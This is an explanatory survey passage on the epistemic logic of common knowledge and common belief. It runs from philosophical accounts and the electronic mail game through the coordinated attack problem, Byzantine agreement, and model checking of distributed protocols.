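An event *indicates* something to a person if their reason to believe that the event took place gives them reason to believe that thing. The first and third conditions give Ann and Bob both reason to believe that the train will not run. The second gives Ann reason to believe that Bob has reason to believe that the announcement was made. If she also has reason to believe that he draws the same conclusions from it as she does, she has reason to believe that he has reason to believe that the train will not run. The same step leads to the next level, and so on without end.

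The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Lewis's hierarchy as a chain of implications, not steps in anyone's actual reasoning. Ann still has a reason to believe level 50 even if she stops reasoning after the second level or never starts. But she can have a reason to believe something without believing it, so Lewis's hierarchy is weaker than C p. Only someone who followed up every reason would hold all the beliefs in C p.

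Schiffer looked for a finite basis in people's situation. In his example, two people with normal sight sit facing each other across a table with a candle on it. Anyone in that position knows that there is a candle and that both of them are in that position. Schiffer adds the general principle that if being in the position is enough for knowing something, it is also enough for knowing that it is enough. So each person knows that the other is in the position and that anyone in it knows about the candle, and can conclude that the other knows about the candle. Being in the position is therefore enough for knowing this too, so the principle applies again.

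According to van Ditmarsch and colleagues, Clark and Catherine Marshall proposed in 1981 that people often establish common knowledge through "co-presence". If two people and an object are openly present together, each person assumes that the other is paying attention and reasoning normally, and neither needs to check the levels. The dialogue by van Ditmarsch and colleagues also quotes Friedell's principle that if Bob sees Ann look at him, then Ann sees Bob look at her. So whenever they make eye contact, both believe that they do, and by the induction rule this is common belief.

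One character in the dialogue objects that somebody's attention may have wandered during an announcement. Another replies that people were supposed to pay attention, so we may treat the information as common knowledge, just as courts presume that citizens know the law. This is a good reason to hold people responsible, but it does not make an inattentive listener believe what was announced.

All these accounts use a proposition that everybody believes whenever it is true, and the fixed-point definition requires one too. The finite-mind objection therefore counts against the infinite list only if we read the list as describing separate thoughts.

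### The sailboat

Lederman has a different objection, which would apply even to ideal reasoners. In his example, two game show contestants, Roman and Columba, see a toy boat with a 100 cm mast and then a second boat with a 300 cm mast. If the second mast is taller than the first and both contestants press a button, each wins $1,000. Otherwise, anyone who presses pays $100. Both can clearly see the second boat and each other's faces, so it seems obvious that they commonly know the second mast is taller than 100 cm.

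But people judge heights imprecisely. Lederman supposes, roughly in line with published measurements, that when two heights differ by 3%, people correctly pick the taller one 80% of the time. That is not accurate enough for knowledge. So if the mast looks r cm tall to one contestant, then for all that contestant knows, it looks 0.97r cm tall to the other.

1. The mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman. For all he knows, it looks 291 cm tall to Columba.
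2. If it did look 291 cm tall to Columba, then for all she would know, it looks about 282 cm tall to Roman.
3. After 37 such steps, the height is 0.97^37 × 300 cm, or about 97 cm.
4. If the mast looked 97 cm tall to one of them, then for all that contestant would know, it is 97 cm tall.

Level 38 of "the mast is taller than 100 cm" therefore fails. As in the number puzzle, a path of arrows leads to a world where the proposition is false, but here each arrow stands for a small difference in how the mast looks to two people. The argument holds even if the contestants know their own minds perfectly, since each step relies only on what one of them doesn't know about the other's mind.

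The argument also needs the contestants to know these facts about perception, to know that they both know them, and so on up to the same high levels. Lederman imagines that the hosts explain the facts to them publicly. If public information gave ideal reasoners common knowledge, this explanation would give the contestants common knowledge of the facts. But then the steps above would show that they lack common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm, even though this is just as public.

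Lederman extends the argument to other features. We can vary the boat's width and shape as well as its height until it looks as though it might be a large piece of canvas on a pole. We can also vary Roman's appearance until he looks as though he might be a rock. Since rocks know nothing, the contestants would then have no common knowledge of anything. The argument also works for common belief if we replace "knows" with "justifiedly believes" and assume that ideal reasoners believe only what they have justification for.

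Lederman treats this as a reason to explore the hypothesis that people never have common knowledge or belief. He grants that it does not prove the hypothesis, because people seldom have such precise public information about their own perception.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Immerman replies that people often know that there are gaps in the range of possibilities. If Roman knows that thieves have taken every mast between 100 and 300 cm, he will not consider the heights in between possible, so the small steps cannot begin. This blocks the argument wherever such gaps exist, but it does not show that the contestants have common knowledge. Even if each of them privately knew about the theft, a chain of doubts could pass through a world where one of them has not heard of it.

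In another reply, Richmond Thomason treats common belief as an idealisation, like others in logic and economics. People may adopt a shared supposition for a practical purpose and ignore tiny differences that do not matter for that purpose. This defends the use of common belief in models but gives up the claim that people literally hold every belief in the hierarchy.

Lederman thinks we can explain coordination without common knowledge. Roman should press his button if he knows that Columba will press hers, and he can know this from experience. When everyone can see that a combination of actions is best for all of them, people usually do their part, as when one diner passes the soup to another and neither drops it. We could restrict this generalisation to cases where level 4 holds, but Lederman doubts that people check even that many levels. He thinks they respond to visible cues, such as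 a partner who looks at the boat and then meets their eye.

### The electronic mail game

In 1989, the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a game in which a thousand levels are not as good as infinitely many. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, analyse it as a version of the coordinated attack problem, in which two generals must attack together. We can use the same structure for a dinner.

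Ann and Bob might meet at a restaurant, which has a 10% chance of being closed. Only Ann knows whether it is open. If it is, her computer automatically e-mails Bob's, Bob's computer confirms, Ann's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each e-mail has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Ann and Bob each see only how many e-mails their own computer has sent, and then decide separately whether to go.

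If both go and the restaurant is open, each gains 1. Anyone who goes alone, or finds the restaurant closed, loses 2. Staying home is worth 0. If q is the probability that the dinner succeeds, the expected gain from going is q − 2(1 − q), so going makes sense only if q is at least 2/3.

| E-mails sent (Ann, Bob) | Restaurant | Probability | Highest level of "it is open" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | closed | 0.1 | none |
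| 1, 0 | open | 0.00900 | none |
| 1, 1 | open | 0.00891 | 1 |
| 2, 1 | open | 0.00882 | 2 |
| 2, 2 | open | 0.00873 | 3 |

The table continues in the same way, and each e-mail that arrives adds one level. When the restaurant is open, 99 e-mails arrive on average, so levels 1 to 99 hold on a typical evening, but Ann and Bob never go.

1. If the restaurant is closed, Ann knows it and stays at home.
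2. Suppose Bob has received nothing. Either the restaurant is closed (0.1) or Ann's first e-mail got lost (0.009). The probability that it is closed is 0.1/0.109, or about 0.92, so Bob stays at home.
3. Suppose Ann has sent one e-mail and received no confirmation. Either her e-mail got lost (0.009) or Bob's confirmation did (0.00891). The first is slightly more likely, with a probability of about 0.503, and in that case Bob stays at home by step 2. The probability that he goes is therefore at most 0.497, which is less than 2/3, so Ann stays at home.
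4. Suppose Bob has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more. With probability 0.503, his confirmation got lost, and Ann stays at home by step 3. So Bob stays at home too.
5. The same reasoning covers every later case. Whoever is waiting for a reply thinks it slightly more likely that their own last e-mail got lost than that the reply did. If it got lost, the other person is in a case that an earlier step has already covered.

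A more reliable network does not help. If each e-mail gets lost with probability ε, then someone who receives no reply should believe with probability 1/(2 − ε) that their own last e-mail got lost, and this is above 1/2 however small ε is. The argument works whenever the loss from a failed evening exceeds the gain from a successful one, and each e-mail is less likely to get lost than the restaurant is to be closed. But if Ann and Bob commonly knew that the restaurant was open, each could go because they expected the other to.

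### What the game assumes about the players

This reasoning requires Ann and Bob to have common knowledge of the payoffs and the error rate, calculate probabilities exactly, and take for granted that the other does the same. They must also follow an argument that gets longer with each e-mail. After 100 e-mails, a player has to rule out about 100 earlier cases in turn, each time relying on the other's reasoning about the case before.

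Agents with limited reasoning may do better than those with unlimited reasoning. Suppose Ann and Bob can each follow only ten steps of reasoning, and each expects the other to go to dinner in any case those steps don't cover. Once their computers have exchanged a dozen e-mails, each expects the other to go, so both go.

Ann and Bob would also do better if they could commit to a plan in advance. Morris and Shin show that, when messages are reliable enough, the best plan is for Ann to go whenever the restaurant is open and for Bob to go if he receives at least one e-mail. Ann and Bob then meet on 99% of the evenings when it is open. But Ann has a reason to abandon the plan when no confirmation arrives.

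Even without commitment, they could meet if their interests were the same. Suppose that a player who stays at home while the other goes also loses 2. Going is then worthwhile if the other goes with a probability of at least 2/5. When Ann has sent one e-mail and received no confirmation, she assigns a probability of 0.497 to Bob having received it. This is above 2/5, so Ann can go if Bob plans to go after one e-mail.

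Morris and Shin call the original result an artefact of a foolish communication system, since nobody has to send endless confirmations. But they report that two players face the same difficulty without such messages if each receives a slightly inaccurate private signal about the payoffs. *Faulty Communication* finds that the result also holds with more realistic timing of the messages and with more players, as long as they never all meet at once.

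### Belief with high probability

In the electronic mail game, a large number of levels brings Ann and Bob no closer to coordinating. A better approximation keeps all the levels but weakens the belief at each one. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) replaces certainty with a probability of at least p. Here p is a number such as 0.99, not a proposition. An event is *p-evident* if everybody gives it probability at least p whenever it occurs. An event X is *common p-belief* if some p-evident event has occurred and, whenever that event occurs, everybody gives X probability at least p.

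Suppose Ann's computer sends Bob one e-mail when the restaurant is open, and Bob's computer sends no confirmation. There are then only three cases.

| Case | Probability | Ann's probability that the e-mail arrived | Bob's probability that it arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, no e-mail | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Open, e-mail lost | 0.009 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Open, e-mail received | 0.891 | 0.99 | 1 |

Suppose the evident event is "the e-mail arrived". Whenever it occurs, Bob is certain of it and Ann gives it a probability of 0.99, so it is 0.99-evident. Both are then also certain that the restaurant is open, so "the restaurant is open" is common 0.99-belief. If belief required certainty instead of high probability, level 2 would already fail, because Ann cannot rule out that the e-mail got lost.

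With endless confirmations, "it is open" never becomes common p-belief for any p of 1/2 or more. Any collection of cases in which the restaurant is open includes a case with the fewest e-mails. In that case, one player thinks it more likely than not that the true case has one e-mail fewer and so lies outside the collection. The collection therefore cannot be p-evident. Measured by common p-belief, Ann and Bob are closer to common knowledge after one unconfirmed e-mail than after a thousand confirmed ones.

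It also leads them both to go to dinner. If Bob goes whenever he receives the e-mail, Ann expects to gain 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2, or 0.97, by going. These plans form an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither can do better by changing their plan alone. More generally, in a game with finitely many players and actions, if a plan is an equilibrium under common knowledge of the payoffs and every player would do strictly worse by departing from it, then for some p below 1, common p-belief in the payoffs is enough to sustain it.

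With probabilities, it also matters whether we build the levels by alternating between people or by requiring "everybody believes" at each level. The two methods are equivalent for certainty, but they can differ for probabilistic belief. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) gives an example with six equally likely states, where an event occurs in states 1, 2 and 3. One person can tell {1, 2}, {3}, {4} and {5, 6} apart, and the other can tell only {1, 3, 4} from {2, 5, 6}. Let "believes" mean "gives a probability of at least 0.6", and let the true state be 3. Every alternating chain, such as "the first believes that the second believes that the first believes…", is then true. But "everybody believes" holds at level 1 only in states 1 and 3, at level 2 only in state 3, and at level 3 nowhere, because the second person gives state 3 a probability of just 1/3. Common p-belief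 requires "everybody believes" at each level, so it fails here.

Common p-belief is also not enough when people choose from a continuous range of actions. In an example from Morris and Shin, two friends want to meet on a long street, at the bar at one end if the weather is dry and at the restaurant at the other end if it is wet. One sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is right 99% of the time, so the weather is common 0.99-belief whenever the forecast is right. Each friend wants to stand as close as possible to the other, so each chooses the average of the other's two possible positions, weighted by their probabilities.

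Let a be the distance between the first friend's dry-weather and wet-weather positions, and b the same distance for the second. Averaging gives a = 0.98b and b = 0.98a. Then a = 0.9604a, so a must be 0. Both therefore go to the same spot whatever the weather. This is true however accurate the forecast is, as long as it is sometimes wrong.

Lederman objects that common p-belief still relies on common certainty, because the results that make it useful assume that players are commonly certain of other things, such as one another's rationality and prior probabilities. If we allow similar assumptions about perception, a version of the sailboat argument shows that Roman and Columba lack even common p-belief that the mast is taller than 100 cm. The objection also applies to the dinner example, where Ann and Bob take the error rate for granted at every level.

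### What people do

People often care whether something is common knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* describes someone in a restaurant who does an impression of a colleague and then notices him at the bar. If the colleague does not know that the mimic has seen him, both can pretend he heard nothing.

In 2014, Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker tested whether this difference affects coordination. Participants imagined a Stag Hunt, in which two hunters who cannot talk choose between hunting large prey, which requires both of them, and safely catching smaller prey alone. They chose the joint hunt more often when a public smoke signal announced the large prey than when the news reached them through a series of one-way messages.

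De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) point out in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* that this result does not show what the participants were thinking. A public signal might trigger coordination directly, as the full moon does when corals release their eggs and sperm together. The researchers therefore asked people what they thought others believed.

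In the first study, 60 participants read three short stories about Edward and Sally. In the public version of one story, the two see a car crash together. In another version, only Edward sees it, and Sally's roommate tells her that it happened and that Edward saw it. Participants rated from 1 to 100 how certain they were that Edward was thinking various things. The simplest was that a crash had happened. The others added two, four or six levels of knowledge to this fact. The thought with two levels was "Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash".

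For public events, the average rating was 87.7 for the event itself and 76.2, 74.1 and 72.5 for two, four and six further states. If people had to build each level from the one before, we would expect the ratings to fall much more steeply. Ratings for the deeper beliefs were far lower when the events were not public.

The researchers also showed participants a sentence with 18 nested states of knowledge, which nobody could follow. Participants chose which of three commentators they agreed with. The first thought the belief was justified at any depth, the second thought it was not, and the third thought there was no way to tell. For public events, 63.3% agreed with the first commentator, compared with 23.3% when only one character knew that the other knew.

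A second study showed 57 participants cartoons of two security guards who see someone spill coffee in a library. When the guards saw the spill and each other in the open, 89.5% of participants accepted the belief with 18 nested states, compared with 17.5% when each guard saw the spill from a hidden position. Both samples were small, and participants judged the beliefs of fictional characters rather than their own. But the results fit Lewis's account well, because people accepted that a public event justifies beliefs too deep for them to think through.

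The participants also credited the guards with beliefs they had no reason to hold. Even when neither guard knew that the other had seen the spill, participants gave average ratings of 30 to 36 to such beliefs about the other guard's knowledge. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people sometimes generalize from a few levels of belief to all the rest. Two of the three researchers made a similar mistake while designing the second study. They credited a character with one level of belief too many, and so left out a question that should have separated two of the conditions. The third researcher noticed the mistake.

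## Can messages create common belief?

A public event can establish every level of a belief at once. Computers on a network usually have no public events, so they inform one another by sending messages, which may arrive late or not at all. The standard illustration is the *coordinated attack problem*, which Jim Gray formalised in 1978.

Suppose Ann and Bob are generals whose armies occupy two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. If both attack at the same time, they will win, but an army that attacks alone will lose. They have made no plans yet and can communicate only by messenger. A messenger normally needs an hour to cross the valley, but may get lost or be captured. Tonight every messenger happens to get through. How long will it take the generals to arrange an attack?

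Messages that might not arrive cannot create common belief, as *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) explains. Suppose Ann sends Bob an order to attack at dawn, but will not attack unless she knows that he has received it. Bob sends a reply. He knows that Ann is waiting for it, so he will not attack unless he knows that she has received it. Ann therefore sends a confirmation, but now she needs to know whether that arrived, and the same problem recurs with every further message.

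| Messages delivered | Who cannot tell whether the last one arrived | Highest level of "Ann has ordered an attack" |
|---|---|---|
| none | | none |
| order | Ann | 1 |
| order, reply | Bob | 2 |
| order, reply, confirmation | Ann | 3 |

As with the dinner e-mails, each delivered message adds one level and no more.

### Why no number of messages is enough

Halpern and Moses call each possible course of events a *run* of the system. A world is a moment in some run. An agent's local history consists of its starting information, the messages it has sent and received, and its clock readings. Its arrows link all the worlds in which it has the same local history. These arrows satisfy S5, so the results below concern knowledge.

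Their theorem covers systems in which any message may fail to arrive. In such a system, whatever is common knowledge at a given time would also have been common knowledge then if no message had arrived. The proof follows a chain of runs.

1. Take any run and find the last message delivered before the given time. Suppose it went to Bob.
2. Compare this with a run in which that message got lost and nothing arrived after it. Ann received nothing later in either run, so her local history is the same in both.
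3. Since Ann's arrows link the two worlds in both directions, the same worlds are reachable from each. So the same propositions are common knowledge in both.
4. The new run has one delivered message fewer. Repeat the argument until there are none left.

The generals need common knowledge because neither may attack alone. Suppose both are attacking. Ann follows a fixed protocol, so she also attacks in every world that she cannot distinguish from the actual one. If the protocol is correct, Bob attacks in all those worlds too. Ann therefore knows that both are attacking, and so does Bob, by the same reasoning. So whenever both are attacking, everybody knows it, and by the induction rule it is common knowledge.

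If no message arrives, nobody attacks, so the attack is not common knowledge. The theorem implies that the attack cannot become common knowledge in any other run either. Therefore, a protocol that prevents either general from attacking alone also prevents them from attacking together.

The theorem does not rule out all new common knowledge. If all the agents can see the same clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock, even if no one sends a message.

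### How small can the risk be?

Generals can do better if they accept a small risk of attacking alone. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) studies a protocol by Varghese and Lynch that runs for a fixed number of rounds, R. In each round, the generals send each other everything they know. Ann also picks a random whole number k from 1 to R and includes it in her messages.

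Each general tracks an *information level*, which starts at 0 and rises to n + 1 when the general learns that the other has reached n. After the last round, a general attacks if they know k, know that both are willing to attack, and have an information level of at least k. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that a general has information level n exactly when they know that level n − 1 of knowledge about who is willing holds, but do not know that level n holds.

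The two information levels never differ by more than one, so the generals can disagree only if k equals the higher level, which has a probability of 1/R. With 100 rounds, the risk is at most 1% whichever messengers the enemy stops, as long as the enemy chooses them without knowing k.

No protocol can do better. Varghese and Lynch showed that the risk is at least 1/(R + 1), and Lehnherr and Rajsbaum raised this bound to 1/R, again using a chain of runs. To show this for two generals, let ε be the greatest risk of disagreement that the protocol allows, and suppose both are willing.

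1. If every message arrives, both must attack.
2. Stop Ann's message in the last round. She cannot tell, so she still attacks for certain, and Bob attacks with probability at least 1 − ε.
3. Now stop Bob's messages in the last two rounds as well. Bob cannot tell, because any news of the change would have had to reach him in Ann's last message. His probability stays the same, so Ann's is at least 1 − 2ε.
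4. Continue in this way, going back one more round each time. After R steps, one general has received nothing at all but attacks with probability at least 1 − Rε.
5. A general who has received nothing must not attack, because the other may be unwilling. So 1 − Rε cannot be more than 0, and ε is at least 1/R.

### Certain delivery at an uncertain time

Common knowledge can fail to arise even if every message arrives. If there is no limit on how long a message may take, the argument from the chain of runs still applies, because Bob has the same information whether a message is lost or still on its way.

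A strict limit on delivery time is not enough either. In the earlier example of a message that arrives either at once or after one second, each further level of "Ann knows that Bob knows" takes another second. After a minute, 60 levels hold, but the infinitely many levels never all hold at the same time.

The problem is uncertainty about the delay, not the delay itself. If messages always took exactly one second, and this were common knowledge, the content would become common knowledge one second after Ann sent it. The same would happen if she and Bob shared a clock and she wrote the sending time in the message, because both would know that it must have arrived by one second after that time.

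Ann and Bob must also have common knowledge of how they choose their actions. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) gives an example in which two agents must agree on one of their starting values, 0 or 1. Even if the starting values are common knowledge, one agent's choice cannot become common knowledge unless her strategy is common knowledge too.

In all of these cases, common knowledge has to arise for everyone at the same moment. By the fixed-point axiom, everybody knows C p whenever it is true, and nobody knows it when it is false, because only true things can be known. So when C p becomes true, every agent comes to know it at that moment, and every agent's local history must change too.

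Real systems can't ensure this. Halpern and Moses prove that if small shifts in timing can always go unnoticed, nothing becomes common knowledge unless it was common knowledge at the start. Strictly speaking, this applies to people too. If the muddy children may take in their father's words at slightly different moments, his announcement never becomes common knowledge.

### Assuming that the message arrives

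The argument about simultaneity depends on the fact that whatever is known is true. If C p is common belief instead, everybody still believes C p whenever it is true, but somebody may also believe it when it is false. When C p becomes true, an agent whose local history has not changed must already have believed C p a moment earlier. So either everybody's local history changes at once, or somebody believed C p before it was true.

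This lets a single message create common belief. Suppose both generals assume that every messenger arrives, and Ann sends her order. If Bob receives it, each considers only the actual world possible, so they commonly believe that Ann has ordered an attack. If the enemy catches the messenger, Ann still believes that they have this common belief, but Bob believes that she sent nothing, so Ann attacks alone. Mistakes like hers make negative introspection fail for common belief.

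The common belief itself can also be false. Suppose Ann and Bob together send a messenger with an order to a third general, Carol, and both take it for granted that he will reach her. They then commonly believe that Carol has their order, even if the messenger never arrives.

Halpern and Moses describe an "eager" way of ascribing beliefs, in which Ann believes that the message is common knowledge as soon as she sends it, and Bob believes this as soon as he receives it. If messages are sure to arrive within a second, Ann is wrong for at most a second. Distributed databases have a similar "window of vulnerability" when some sites have recorded a transaction and others have not. Actions that depend on the transaction may go wrong during that time.

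To say when such beliefs are safe, Halpern and Moses introduce *internal knowledge consistency*. Beliefs have this property if we can pick out some of the system's runs such that:

- in the chosen runs, everything the agents believe is true; and
- every local history that an agent can have in any run also occurs in one of the chosen runs.

No agent can then ever observe anything that contradicts its beliefs. For the muddy children, we choose the runs in which they all take in their father's words at the same moment. Even if they actually take them in at different moments, they can reason as if his statement were common knowledge, as long as they never find out.

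The trusting generals fail this test if they can see the battlefield. We would have to choose the runs in which the order arrives, but a general who sees that she is attacking alone has a local history that occurs in none of them. The test also covers only what the agents can observe, so their beliefs would still be internally consistent if a mistake did harm that no agent ever noticed.

*Axiomatisation for an asynchronous epistemic logic with sending and receiving messages* (2025) makes another simplifying assumption, that agents take into account only the messages they have already received. For example, if Alice has heard only the first two episodes of a podcast, she does not consider it possible that Bob has heard the third.

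### Weaker kinds of common knowledge

Many tasks don't require everyone to act at exactly the same moment. For such tasks, Halpern and Moses define weaker kinds of common knowledge by changing what "everybody knows" means in the fixed-point equation.

- E_ε p: there is a period of length ε, including the present, in which each agent knows p at some moment.
- E_ev p: each agent knows p at some time during the run.
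- E_T p: each agent knows p when its own clock reads T.

In each case, the new kind of common knowledge is the greatest fixed point.

| Kind | Equation | Coordination it supports | A way to create it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-bounded | X = E_ε(p and X) | All act within ε of one another | A broadcast that reaches everyone within ε of one another |
| Eventual | X = E_ev(p and X) | All act sooner or later | A broadcast that is sure to reach everyone, with no time limit |
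| Timestamped | X = E_T(p and X) | Each acts when its own clock reads T | A dated message with a known maximum delay |

For example, suppose Ann's and Bob's clocks differ by at most two minutes and every messenger arrives within an hour. If Ann's message says that she sent it at noon, then at 13:02 on their own clock, each of them knows its content, knows that the other knows it at 13:02 on the other's clock, and so on. Timestamped common knowledge is ordinary common knowledge at time T if the clocks always agree exactly, and it implies time-bounded common knowledge if they differ by at most ε.

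For eventual common knowledge, the fixed point is stronger than the infinite list. Suppose the generals' messengers keep getting through forever. Each level of "Ann is in favour of attacking" then eventually holds, so the whole list for E_ev is true. But the generals reach the levels one after another, and neither ever knows all of them at once. Halpern and Moses show that the fixed point never holds in this run.

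So the weaker kinds do not let generals coordinate an attack when their messengers may disappear. Even if a protocol only has to ensure that when one general attacks, the other eventually will too, neither can ever attack.

However, failures of communication can become time-bounded common knowledge. Suppose Ann and Bob have synchronised clocks and send each other "OK" every second, but stop as soon as an expected "OK" fails to arrive. If one of Ann's messages goes missing, Bob notices and stops, and a second later Ann notices his silence. "A message has failed" is then common knowledge within a bound of one second.

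### Different moments for different agents

In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Yannai Gonczarowski and Yoram Moses argue that simultaneity is an unintended requirement of the usual definition. Taken literally, this requirement means that nothing said in a video call becomes common knowledge, because the delay on the line varies. They instead tie each person's knowledge to an event that person can observe. The message is common knowledge if Ann, as she sends it, knows that Bob, as he receives it, knows that Ann, as she sends it, knows its content, and so on without end.

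Let E* p mean that each person's event happens at some time in the run, and that whenever it does, that person knows p. Common knowledge of p is the greatest fixed point of X = E*(p and X). If nobody's knowledge changes over time, this definition agrees with the usual one.

The new definition requires the events to *co-occur*, meaning that in every possible run either all of them happen or none does, though they may happen hours apart. If a carrier pigeon takes seven or eight hours but always arrives, its note is common knowledge between the sender as she releases the bird and the receiver as he reads the note.

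Gonczarowski and Moses apply this to two generals who want to attack at sundown and need at least an hour to prepare. Around noon, one general, Ann, learns that conditions will be good and sends an emissary to the other, Bob. The emissary always arrives but takes between one and two hours, and neither general has an accurate clock. Under the usual definition, the news does not become common knowledge before sundown, when it is too late to prepare. Under the new one, it is common knowledge between Ann as she sends the emissary and Bob as he receives him. Each can start preparing then, and they can attack together when they see the sun set.

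This solves the problem of uncertain timing but not the problem of lost messages. If the emissary might never arrive, sending and receiving do not co-occur, so the new kind of common knowledge does not arise for the original generals. It does not arise in the electronic mail game either.

*Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2023) develops a similar idea for belief. In its example, a general sets traps to cut off the enemy's retreat, leaves a soldier behind to tell a second general about them, and moves on. The next morning, a false report convinces the first general that the enemy has captured the second. The second general arrives at noon and attacks, and the traps stop the enemy from escaping. The two generals win together, although they never both believed in the plan at the same time.

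They had *action-stamped* common belief, meaning that each believed, when acting, that the other would do their part, that the other would believe this when acting, and so on. Friedenberg and Halpern prove that this holds throughout a system exactly when everyone who acts believes, when acting, that everyone will do their part. The higher levels follow because each step in a chain of beliefs starts from a moment when somebody is acting, and so leads to a world where everyone does their part.

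The definition applies only to people who act, so a run where nobody acts satisfies it trivially. Unlike Gonczarowski and Moses's definition, it therefore doesn't require the other person ever to act.

### Faulty agents

So far, only the messages could fail. If agents can fail too, they need a way to reason about which of them are working. *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange* (2025) studies agents that must all decide on the same value at the same time, although some may crash or fail to pass on messages. The condition for deciding on a value is common belief among the nonfaulty agents that some agent started with it.

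The hardest case is that of *byzantine* agents, which can send false messages and have false memories. Fruzsa, Kuznets and Schmid (2021), in *Fire!*, point out that such an agent can never rule out that its own records are the result of a malfunction, so it knows very little. They therefore define two weaker attitudes:

- Agent i *believes* p if it knows that p is true provided that i itself is working correctly.
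- Agent i *hopes* p if, provided that i is working correctly, it believes p. A faulty agent thus hopes everything.

Hope is necessary because Ann can work out what Bob would believe if he were working correctly, but not what he would believe if his inputs were wrong.

They apply these notions to a task in which agents may observe a signal, START, and may respond with an action, FIRE. Let f be the largest number of agents that can be faulty. The task has three requirements:

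- *Correctness*: if at least 2f + 1 agents learn that a correct agent observed START, all correct agents eventually fire.
- *Unforgeability*: a correct agent fires only if some correct agent observed START.
- *Relay*: if one correct agent fires, all correct agents eventually do.

Let s be "a correct agent observed START". *Eventual common hope* of s is the greatest fixed point of X = E_h(s and X), where E_h(Y) means that each agent hopes Y now or later. Fruzsa and colleagues prove that if unforgeability and relay hold, an agent may fire only if it believes both s and that s is eventual common hope. Conversely, if agents fire exactly when they believe this, unforgeability and relay hold.

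One level of hope is not enough in general. Suppose one of three agents may be faulty, and an agent that has not seen START needs two independent reports of it to be convinced. Ann and Bob both see START and tell everyone. Carol is faulty and tells Bob, but not Ann, that she saw it too. Bob has two reports besides his own observation, so he can conclude that every correct agent will eventually be convinced. Ann has only Bob's report. For all she knows, Bob is faulty and told Carol nothing, which would leave Carol with a single report. If one level were enough for firing, Bob would fire and Ann never would.

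But if a system meets the three requirements and has at least 3f + 1 agents, one level of eventual hope implies all the others.

1. Suppose every agent eventually hopes s. At least 2f + 1 agents are correct, and each of these eventually believes s.
2. By correctness, all correct agents eventually fire.
3. An agent that fires must believe s and that everyone eventually hopes s. So every agent eventually hopes both of these things.
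4. By the induction rule for eventual common hope, s is eventual common hope.

Four agents are therefore enough if one may be faulty. They need not exchange endless confirmations, because the firing rules ensure that if the first level of hope holds, all the other levels hold too.

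## What does it cost to check common belief in a finite system?

*Model checking* means deciding whether a formula is true in a given model or system. It lets protocol designers find out by computer whether the agents reach a common belief, instead of proving it by hand. If a finite model lists all its worlds and arrows, we can check C p by searching backwards from the worlds where p is false, as before. Each round rejects every world from which some agent's arrow leads to a world where p is false or to one already rejected. When a round rejects nothing new, C p is true at exactly the worlds that remain.

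The search follows each arrow backwards at most once, so its running time is proportional to the number of worlds and arrows. For a longer formula, we evaluate the smallest parts first and then treat each of them as a basic fact. Shilov and Garanina show in *Combining Knowledge and Fixpoints* (2002) that the total time is proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula, even if the formula contains the usual operators for time. Checking whether a formula is satisfiable is much harder because the algorithm has to find a model first.

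### A lost acknowledgement

In the *bit-transmission protocol*, a sender transmits a bit over an unreliable channel and repeats it until an acknowledgement arrives. The receiver sends acknowledgements once it has the bit. The sender sees the bit and whether an acknowledgement has arrived. The receiver sees only what it has received. Let p be "the bit is 0".

| World | Bit | Receiver has the bit | Sender has an acknowledgement | Round in which the search rejects it |
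|---|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | 0 | no | no | 1 |
| b0 | 0 | yes | no | 2 |
| c0 | 0 | yes | yes | 3 |
| a1 | 1 | no | no | 1 |
| b1 | 1 | yes | no | 1 |
| c1 | 1 | yes | yes | 1 |

The sender cannot tell a0 from b0, or a1 from b1. The receiver cannot tell a0 from a1, b0 from c0, or b1 from c1. Every world also has a loop for each agent.

The search rejects every world, so p is not common knowledge even at c0, where the acknowledgement has arrived and both agents know that the bit is 0. If the program records which arrow caused each rejection, it can print a counterexample. For c0, this is the path c0 → b0 → a0 → a1. The receiver considers it possible that its acknowledgement got lost. In that case, the sender would consider it possible that the bit never arrived, and if it never arrived, the receiver would consider it possible that the bit is 1.

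Now suppose the sender always assumes that the bit has arrived. Its arrows from a0 and b0 then lead only to b0, and those from a1 and b1 lead only to b1. The search rejects a0 and the three worlds where the bit is 1, and then stops. At b0 and c0, the agents now commonly believe that the bit is 0. At a0, the sender wrongly believes that they have this common belief.

### Too many worlds to list

Engineers usually write protocols as programs rather than as lists of worlds. A program with m Boolean variables can have up to 2^m states, which is about 10^12 for 40 variables. An algorithm whose running time is linear in the number of states may therefore need time exponential in the number of variables. This is the *state explosion problem*.

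Model checkers reduce the problem by working with formulas that describe whole sets of states. In the bit-transmission protocol, the search starts from the set "the bit is 1". Among the states that can actually occur, the set of rejected worlds is then:

- after round 1, "the bit is 1 or the receiver does not have it";
- after round 2, "the bit is 1 or the sender has no acknowledgement";
- after round 3, all states.

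These descriptions would be just as short if the program had a hundred other variables that didn't affect what the agents know about the bit.

Many tools store the formulas as *binary decision diagrams* (BDDs), which are charts of yes-or-no questions about the variables. A full decision tree for "a or (b and c)" has eight endpoints. Merging identical parts and leaving out questions that make no difference reduces it to three questions and two endpoints. For a given order of questions, formulas that are true in the same states have the same diagram, so a program can easily check whether a round has changed anything.

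*Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic* (Lomuscio and Penczek, 2015) describes how the tool MCMAS uses these diagrams. MCMAS first computes which states the system can reach from its initial state, since a state that never occurs should not give an agent doubts. It then represents each agent's arrows by a formula that is true of two states when the agent's own variables have the same values in both. To carry out a round, it combines this formula with the one for the current set and removes the variables of the second state, which leaves a formula for all states with an arrow into the set.

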